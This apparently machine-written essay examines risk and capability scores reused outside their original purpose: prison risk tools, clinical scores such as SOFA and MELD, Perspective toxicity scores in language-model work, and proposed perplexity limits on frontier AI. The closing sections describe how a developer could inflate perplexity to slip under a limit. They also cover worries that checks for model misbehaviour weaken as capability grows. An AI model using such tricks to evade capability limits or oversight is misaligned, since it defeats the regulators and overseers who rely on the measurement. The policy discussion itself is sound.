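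On 26 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to move suitable prisoners to home confinement. He listed PATTERN among the factors to consider, along with age, health, conduct in prison and type of offence. He told the Bureau not to give priority to prisoners rated above minimum risk.

This changed both the outcome that mattered and the consequences of an error. People in home confinement are still in custody, under restrictions, and the bureau can send them back to prison. Suppose a prisoner with lung disease has a 30% chance of rearrest in the three years after release. If arrests were spread evenly, the chance over six months would be about 5%. It would be higher if most arrests came early, and lower if home confinement prevented some. Keeping this prisoner in prison had also become much more dangerous. Yet the cut-off for priority was stricter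 than the one for time credits, which also let low-risk prisoners qualify.

Officials had reasons to use PATTERN. They had to choose quickly among a very large number of prisoners, and building a new score would have taken months. Older prisoners also tend to get lower risk scores and were in more danger from the virus, so low risk scores and high medical risk often coincided. The rule did the most harm when they didn't, as with a seriously ill prisoner who had a long record.

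### RisCanvi and the prosecutors

Catalonia's prisons have used the RisCanvi algorithm since 2009 to rate each prisoner as low, medium or high risk. It combines 20 fixed facts, such as age at first offence, with 23 that can change, such as education. It predicts whether a prisoner will return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release. Prison staff use the rating in their evaluations, which courts consider when deciding on parole. Staff seem to agree with the rating in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

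Singh and Castillo describe several cases of reported misuse in which RisCanvi gave a high score, the evaluation team lowered it and explained why, and prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose release. They cite a 2026 article by P. Jimenez Arandia in the Spanish newspaper *Público*, "An algorithm hinders the reintegration of vulnerable prisoners in Catalonia" (translated headline). They do not give the number of cases or say whether judges accepted the prosecutors' argument.

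RisCanvi's makers meant the score to inform a professional evaluation, but the prosecutors used it to rebut one. This kind of off-label use is subtler than the others because the outcome, the population and even the parole decision are the ones the makers intended.

Evaluation teams make mistakes, so a prosecutor could reasonably argue that a court should see a score the team rejected, provided the court also sees the team's reasons and knows how accurate the score is. Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison. The error rates they found imply that out of every 1,000 people released, RisCanvi would flag about 82, of whom about 45 would return. It would miss about 245 others who returned. A flagged person was therefore about twice as likely to return as an unflagged one, but nearly half of those flagged did not return.

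The original score can also be out of date. Staff should reassess prisoners every six months, but the gaps are often longer, and progress in prison may not lower the score. The team may know about a completed treatment programme or a job offer that the score does not reflect.

Prosecutors might have opposed release in these cases even without a score. El Món's *Aquests són els motius del bloqueig sistemàtic de la fiscalia* (2026) reports a study from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona that found that Catalan prosecutors block access to the open prison regime and focus more on risk and punishment than on rehabilitation. If so, RisCanvi gave them another argument for a position they already held.

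Singh and Castillo propose replacing the model. They built 78 alternatives of similar accuracy and found that the alternatives disagreed about roughly 30% of people. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these models produces, because they think doubt should favour the defendant. For every 1,000 people released, this would correctly flag about 200 who return to prison, instead of 45. It would also wrongly flag about 197, instead of 37, unless the prisons chose a higher cut-off. Prosecutors who quoted the new scores without the team's corrections would have nearly five times as many high ratings to cite.

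## Three clinical scores moved to new decisions

Hospitals record illness and death, so unlike sentencing courts, they can test a reused score on the outcome that matters to them. Researchers tested a liver disease score this way before the American transplant system adopted it. For two other scores, one for identifying patients who need extra care and one for rationing ventilators, the decisive tests came after hospitals had already chosen the scores.

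### Health costs as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

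The score uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict what their care will cost the next year. Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex needs, and hospitals used it for that. But the industry judged such scores by how well they predicted costs, so the off-label step was treating a ranking by cost as a ranking by need.

Cost was not a foolish choice. Sicker people usually cost more, insurers record every bill, and the programmes aim partly to save money. But patients generate bills only when they receive care:

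cost = care needed × share of that care received

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One gets 90% of it, while the other, who has trouble reaching a clinic or taking time off work, gets 70%. Their costs are $9,000 and $7,000, so even a score that predicted cost perfectly would rank the second patient lower, although they are equally ill.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

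To test calibration, they asked whether Black and white patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y:

average Y for Black patients at score R = average Y for white patients at score R

Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

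In the study's best-known result, a simulation that removed this gap raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which a real score has to predict.

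Refitting gives a more realistic figure. The researchers built three new scores from the hospital's data, changing only the outcome, and compared the top 3% of patients under each:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Emergency and hospital costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
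| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but captured less of the future spending, which matters for a programme meant mainly to save money.

Doctors could overrule the score but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

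The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried predicting an outcome that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, they were working on a better version for a future release.

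*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that this score would have passed a conventional validation study, because cost is a reliable and well-measured outcome. That is true if the study tests the score only against costs. Testing it against illness, separately for each racial group, revealed the problem, and the hospital already had the data for that test.

### SOFA and the plans for rationing ventilators

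The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24. Higher numbers mean worse function. A European working group developed it in 1994 for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024) quote a warning from the paper that introduced the score, that its purpose was "not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications".

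SOFA still predicted death fairly well. Among 75,601 patients in American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015, Sherak and colleagues found an AUC of 0.735, compared with 0.628 for age alone. Planners who needed a rationing rule in early 2020 therefore had some reason to choose SOFA. In a survey of 26 American policies for rationing care to Covid-19 patients, 20 used it, according to Healio's *SOFA score 'inadequate' for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021).

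These plans sorted patients into tiers. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes three influential versions. Pennsylvania gave top priority to patients with scores below 6, New York to those below 8 and Maryland to those below 9. In a severe shortage, only the top tier would receive intensive care.

Robert Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on 675 Covid-19 patients who went on ventilators in the southwestern United States between March and August 2020. Nearly 60% died or went to hospice care. Healio reports that SOFA's AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone.

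One explanation is that most of these patients had only one failing organ, the lungs, which gives a score that adds up organ failures little basis for telling them apart. For the lungs, 83.5% scored 3 or 4, while over 90% scored 0 or 1 for the liver, for the heart and circulation, and for blood clotting.

Sherak and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because scores varied as much among their 2,648 Covid-19 patients as among ordinary intensive care patients. They suggest that age may matter more in Covid-19. In their Covid-19 group, age had an AUC of 0.795 and SOFA 0.679, whereas SOFA had the higher AUC in ordinary intensive care. Many guidelines treated a SOFA score of 6 or more as a sign of poor survival, but only 33% of the Covid-19 patients who scored that high died.

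A smaller study found the opposite. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.883 among 320 Covid-19 patients in severe respiratory distress, but only 111 of them went on ventilators. Planners needed a score that could rank patients who all needed ventilators, which is harder than ranking a mix of very sick and less sick patients.

Adding age improves the predictions. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, built a combined score at 12 Midwestern hospitals and tested it at ten others, where it had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for SOFA alone. SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died. Many states had removed age from their plans, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Someone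 who thinks it wrong to ration care by age may accept a less accurate rule for that reason, but fewer patients would probably survive under it.

### SOFA scores and race

The same SOFA score can also mean different risks for different groups. Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. Under Pennsylvania's tiers, 2.7% of Black patients in the top tier died, compared with 3.8% of white patients, which means Black patients had to be healthier to get the same priority.

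The researchers raised the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points, which made death rates among eligible Black and white patients match. They then counted the Black patients whom the original cut-offs had wrongly excluded. In a severe shortage, Pennsylvania's system would have wrongly denied top priority in up to 15.6% of Black patients' stays. In a mild shortage, it would have done so in 2.3% of stays, but these wrongful exclusions made up more than half of all exclusions of Black patients.

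Creatinine, a waste product that SOFA uses to measure kidney function, may be part of the problem. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients with equally healthy kidneys, so they score more points. Black patients in the study were also about eight years younger on average, but adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis did not remove the difference.

The evidence from Covid-19 patients is less clear. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found higher SOFA scores among Black patients but no significant difference in hospital deaths, which suggests the score overstated their risk. But Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference in death rates between Black and white patients above the same SOFA cut-offs.

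None of the 22 hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied ran out of ventilators or put a rationing plan into effect. These error rates therefore describe what the plans would have done, not how many patients lost a ventilator.

### MELD and the transplant waiting list

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) began as a model for predicting survival after a procedure that opens a channel through the liver to relieve pressure in nearby veins. Michael Malinchoc, Patrick Kamath and colleagues built it from data on 231 patients and published it in 2000. In 2002, the United States began using the score to rank adults waiting for a liver transplant.

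The original formula, as given in *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation*, is:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, and INR measures how slowly blood clots. Any value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4.

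Take a hypothetical woman with creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, bilirubin of 4.0 mg/dL and an INR of 1.8. Her score is:

9.57 × 0.182 + 3.78 × 1.386 + 11.20 × 0.588 + 6.43 = 1.7 + 5.2 + 6.6 + 6.4 ≈ 20

She would rank above someone with a score of 15 and below someone with 30. Merck Manuals' *MELD Scores and Mortality* gives a roughly 5–20% risk of death within three months for scores from 20 to 29 on the current version of MELD.

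### The tests before adoption

The people waiting for livers differed from those who had undergone the procedure, and many had other kinds of liver disease. Kamath and colleagues therefore tested the model on four new groups: patients in hospital with failing livers, outpatients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), patients with a disease of the bile ducts, and a mixed group from the 1980s. They published the results in 2001, a year before the change. The outcome to predict was now death within three months. The concordance statistic, a version of the AUC that can also handle survival times, ranged from 0.78 to 0.87.

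Russell Wiesner and colleagues also tested MELD on the waiting list itself, using 3,437 adults who had joined between November 1999 and December 2001, before the new rule. Its AUC for death within three months was 0.83. The older score, which had helped set priorities and relied partly on doctors' judgments about symptoms such as confusion, had an AUC of 0.76. The paper came out in 2003, after the change, but it compared MELD with the method MELD replaced, on the people the new rule would affect.

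To revalidate the score, the developers kept the formula nearly unchanged, applied it to new patients, counted the deaths that the new decision was meant to prevent, and compared the result with existing practice. They also dropped one predictor, the cause of the liver disease, because it added little.

*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) credits MELD with reducing deaths on the waiting list, and cites a 27% fall after a 2016 revision, MELD-Na, added blood sodium to the score. Medical care was also changing over the same years, so the formulas may not account for all of the reduction.

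### How MELD disadvantaged women

Women on the waiting list had about 30% higher odds of dying than men, according to studies cited in *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*. Women's transplant rate was 9% lower than men's before MELD and 14% lower under it. MELD therefore seems to have widened an existing disparity, although *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* says that MELD created it.

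Creatinine again seems to be the main cause. It comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have a lower creatinine level than a man whose kidneys work better. In *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, German women who received transplants without having been on dialysis had an average creatinine level of 0.94, compared with 1.04 for men. Yet their kidneys filtered only 52 millilitres of blood a minute, while the men's filtered 69. Adjusting for sex raised the women's average creatinine level to 1.19.

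The formula explains only part of the gap. A researcher quoted in Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) also cites height and the extra priority the rules gave patients with liver cancer, which is more common in men.

### MELD 3.0

Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021), in *MELD 3.0*, refitted the score on everyone who joined the American waiting list from 2016 to 2018. They added sex and albumin, a protein made by the liver, and lowered the cap on creatinine to 3:

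MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

Suppose the woman in the example has sodium of 132 and albumin of 3.0. If the German adjustment applies to her, a man with equally healthy kidneys would have creatinine of about 1.5 instead of 1.2. With everything else equal, the three versions score them as follows:

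| Version | Woman | Man with the same kidney function | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD (2002) | 20.0 | 22.1 | 2.1 |
| MELD-Na (2016) | 23.3 | 25.1 | 1.8 |
| MELD 3.0 (2023) | 24.2 | 25.2 | 1.0 |

The revision roughly halves the original gap in this example but does not close it.

In Kim and colleagues' data, MELD 3.0 moved a net 8.8% of the patients who died into a higher priority tier. A simulation predicted 7,788 deaths on the waiting list under MELD 3.0 and 7,850 under MELD-Na, a difference of less than 1%.

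The new score took effect in July 2023. Hep's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities* describes a study, involving one of the score's developers, that compared the 12 months before and after the change. The share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1%. Men's share fell from 9.9% to 7.7%, partly because new technology had made more livers usable. The gap between the sexes shrank from 4.5 percentage points to 1.4.

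Later findings are less encouraging. In a study of over 60,000 candidates covered by HCPLive (2026), women at first received more organ offers and transplants, but the improvement did not last. Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap, although in their figures men's advantage in 180-day survival fell from 0.95 percentage points to 0.51. They also stopped following patients who left the list, so their measure, unlike the earlier comparison, excludes women who became too sick for a transplant. MELD 3.0 probably helped women at first, but it is uncertain how much of the gain has lasted.

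### What separates MELD from the other two

MELD entered the transplant system with weights from a different group of patients, so its success depended on evidence that those weights still worked, not on refitting. Hospitals could have run a similar test on the cost score before using it, since they had records of both illness and race. The ventilator planners had a better excuse for not testing SOFA, because there were few Covid-19 patients to test it on in March 2020. That excuse weakened within months. The Yale hospitals in Sherak and colleagues' study automatically recalculated every patient's SOFA score every four hours, so a test after the first wave would have needed little new data.

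MELD also suits the transplant system's rule of giving priority to the sickest patients, because it predicts who will soon die without a transplant. It does not predict who would gain the most years of life from a new liver, so a policy meant to maximise those years would need another score. The care programmes made the further assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and then measured those needs by cost.

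The American transplant registry records what happens to candidates, so researchers could keep testing MELD after its adoption, find that it disadvantaged women, and refit it. But the early tests reported accuracy by type of disease, and a good overall result can hide a problem for a large group. Replacing MELD-Na with MELD 3.0 raised the concordance statistic only from 0.862 to 0.869, yet it correctly moved 15% of women to a higher priority, compared with 4% of men. Women made up 38% of the waiting list, but MELD was in use for 21 years before the adoption of a version that took sex into account.

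## Toxicity and perplexity scores reused in AI development

AI developers took a score meant for moderators of online comments and used it to select training text for language models and to grade the models' output. The score came from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A publisher's software sent Perspective a comment and got back a "toxicity" score from 0 to 1, which moderators could use to decide which comments to look at first. Researchers can check a clinical score against deaths, but AI developers had no comparable record for checking toxicity scores.

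At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, including comments from the New York Times and Vox Media. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, trace how it spread into research. It cost nothing, answered in a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and had Google's name behind it. Once well-known benchmarks relied on it, other researchers needed it too, if only to compare their results. The survey found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Apart from 18 critiques, they divide as follows:

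- 83 tested Perspective itself as a detector of toxic or hateful language
- 50 used it to measure how people talk online
- 29 used it to filter the text that language models learn from
- 61 used it to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring their output

The last two groups, 90 papers in all, took a score built for readers' comments and applied it to the making of AI models.

### What the number means

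Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, so a score reflects the model's confidence under that even split and does not correspond to how far readers agree. They therefore dispute the usual reading of a score of 0.8 as an estimate that eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic.

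The even split matters because far less than half of comments are toxic in most places. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct for the balanced dataset, so toxic comments get this score four times as often as harmless ones. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds that a random comment is toxic are 1 to 19. A score of 0.8 raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. That is acceptable if a moderator reads the comment before deleting it, but a developer who deletes every document above a cut-off, or counts every output above it as a failure, will make many more mistakes than they would expect from the score.

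Even a perfect estimate of readers' reactions would not measure the harm a model does. A chatbot's polite recommendation of a fatal dose of medicine would probably get a low score, while an answer that quotes a racist insult to condemn it may get a high one. Perspective also scores text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses, or what it replies to. It processed only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. That is enough for most comments, but not for a web page or a long chatbot answer.

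Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. But in an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, so toxic posts seem to keep some readers in a discussion. Jigsaw's annotators also followed a looser rule than the definition, because they could label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

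### Errors on dialect and identity

In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective gave harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores because they named an identity. Later researchers found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, slurs that groups have reclaimed, and text about LGBT people. It also missed much of the hatred aimed at minorities, especially when the writer only implied it.

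Perspective also makes errors in languages other than English. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text from elsewhere.

Accuracy also fell when researchers used Perspective to detect something other than toxicity. One group compared its scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgments of political incivility. At the best possible cut-off, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.33, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged.

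Outsiders could measure these errors but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. If Perspective over-flags a dialect, the cause could be the annotators' backgrounds, their instructions or the particular comments they labeled.

Perspective still had advantages. It outperformed academic hate speech detectors in real-world tests, though its own accuracy was poor. The alternative of paying people to label millions of texts is expensive, and reading abuse all day can damage their mental health. Jigsaw also published its finding about identity terms and ran a public competition to fix the problem. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason Perspective's faults are so well documented, and that competitors nobody can inspect may be worse.

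### Filtering and grading with one score

Developers who filter training data with Perspective drop documents that score above a cut-off, as Google and DeepMind have both reported doing. If the filter wrongly discards more African-American English than other English, the model will be trained on less of it and should handle it less well. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on earlier studies and do not estimate how large the effect is in current models.

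Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested for such a downside in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Simple methods, including filtering the training data, lowered the toxicity scores of a model's output. But the models got worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in those groups' dialects. Human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained after the strongest interventions.

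An example with invented numbers shows why that disagreement is to be expected. Suppose Perspective flags 50 of a model's 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are abusive and 10 are harmless remarks about minorities. The developer retrains the model, and it now produces 2 abusive outputs and 8 harmless ones that get flagged:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Abusive outputs among them | 40 | 2 |
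| Harmless outputs among them | 10 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 80% |

The retraining worked, removing 95% of the abuse. But trying to reduce the remaining 10 flags to zero would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless remarks about minorities. The score was a fair guide when it was one measurement among several, but it became a bad one because the developer had already trained the model to lower it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

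A separate check would reveal the problem, but researchers often evaluated the models with Perspective too. Some used its scores to label training examples for methods that steer a model away from toxic text, then used Perspective again to test those methods. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test. Similarly, the cost score in the previous section stayed in use because the industry had judged it by how well it predicted costs.

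### Updates that changed the rankings

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, since slurs change and known biases need fixing. But users could not choose a version, and Jigsaw warned that it would not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old text.

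The paper first examines RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether a model will continue a text offensively. Its creators had scored the sentences for toxicity by September 2020 and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. In February 2023, with the wording unchanged, only 5,228 sentences still scored in the top quarter, and 48,600 scored in the bottom one. The number of opening phrases that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%).

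The researchers then rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that regularly adds new models. HELM had scored each model when it was added and kept the result, so models added at different times had been scored with different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd as its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

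The models' scores were so close together that a change of 1.7 percentage points was enough for one to jump 12 places. At least 11 of the 24 changes in rank happened only because other models moved, and the least toxic models stayed near the top. The updates did not make safe models look dangerous or dangerous ones look safe, but they undermined claims that one model was slightly less toxic than another, and much research on reducing toxicity consists of such claims. One method, published only months earlier, had a worst-case toxicity of 33.2% in its paper and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs. It still looked worse than before against some rival methods, because their scores had fallen further.

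Revising a score doesn't have to cause this confusion. The MELD formula for liver patients has also changed, but each version has a name, a date and published weights, so anyone can recalculate an old result. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest a low-effort safeguard for benchmarks that depend on a service their maintainers can't inspect. The maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a new model. If those scores have changed, they rescore all the older models as well.

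### What replaces Perspective

That safeguard will soon be useless for Perspective, because Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and less demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or run the same test on a new model. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will still have a fixed record to compare new tools with. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

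The main replacements each repeat part of the problem:

- **Detoxify**, the most used open alternative, learned from the data of Jigsaw's own competitions and so inherits its idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did.
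- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are language models that anyone can download and that classify text according to a written policy. The user can therefore define what counts as harmful, but two studies with differently worded policies will be measuring different things.

The downloadable models are the best of these for research, because a researcher's own copy does not change unexpectedly and a study can publish its policy along with its results. Hartmann and colleagues recommend them for now, with human labels wherever possible, but find that no available tool has both a fixed version and clear documentation of what it measures and where that measurement stops being valid. They also want the tool to be independent of what it evaluates, and OpenAI's service does not meet this condition when it is used to grade OpenAI's models.

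### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a new use for perplexity, a much older measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity score describes a model's past performance on a sample of text, so it is not a predictive score in the same sense as a credit score. It becomes one when somebody uses it to forecast what the model will be able to do.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these make 0.01. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of the negative logarithms:

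log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.1) / 4 = 4.61 / 4 ≈ 1.15

perplexity = e^1.15 ≈ 3.2

A perplexity of 3.2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1.

Developers watch perplexity during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published results for the company's own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5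 to about 2.1 for the third model.

Most of that fall is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

### The case for a perplexity limit

Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead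 OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Pachocki mainly argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. A test of a specific skill, such as hacking, covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. He expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. A limit on perplexity could apply before anyone knew. In the post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he also expects current methods of checking models for bad behaviour to get worse in the same range.

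Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, the usual basis for proposed limits. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation. Perplexity reflects these gains, while a cap on computation misses them. The gains seem large. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far below outside estimates.

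### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit.

His first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for, among other things, solving problems and writing working code. Faisal gives the figures he used. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

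| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss puts a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it is supposed to guarantee that no permitted model is too capable.

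These models all date from 2024 and 2025, when the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that almost all the progress came from later stages of training. Pretraining has since begun improving quickly again, so a limit on loss would restrain more of the progress made in 2026 than Kaplan's examples suggest, though it would still not put a ceiling on progress.

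Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), he argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but may otherwise be brilliant.

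A milder version would be enough. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a very low probability, about 1 in 22,000, to a trivial token that makes up 2% of the test text. Each of those tokens now contributes 10 to the average instead of 0.76, and the model's log-perplexity rises to about 0.94. By this measure it is now worse than GPT-4, although its other predictions are as good as before. An inspector would notice a trick this crude, but might miss a subtler change in the training data.

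Developers wanted their models to score well on Perspective, but under a limit they would want them to score badly on perplexity. This is much easier, because any competent developer can produce a high perplexity, while no one can fake a low one on text the model has never seen.

Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies into heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

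### Comparing companies

A common limit also needs a common scale, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

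Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Agreeing on which text to use is harder. OpenAI measured its models on a small set of its own code, and Anthropic used its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. The companies would need one shared set of test texts and a way to keep it out of everyone's training data.

### How much a limit would slow progress

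Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their perplexity does not. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusting for differences in tokens. He then fitted a line that predicts the capability index from perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether he measured perplexity on code or on ordinary web text, which eases one worry about OpenAI's use of code.

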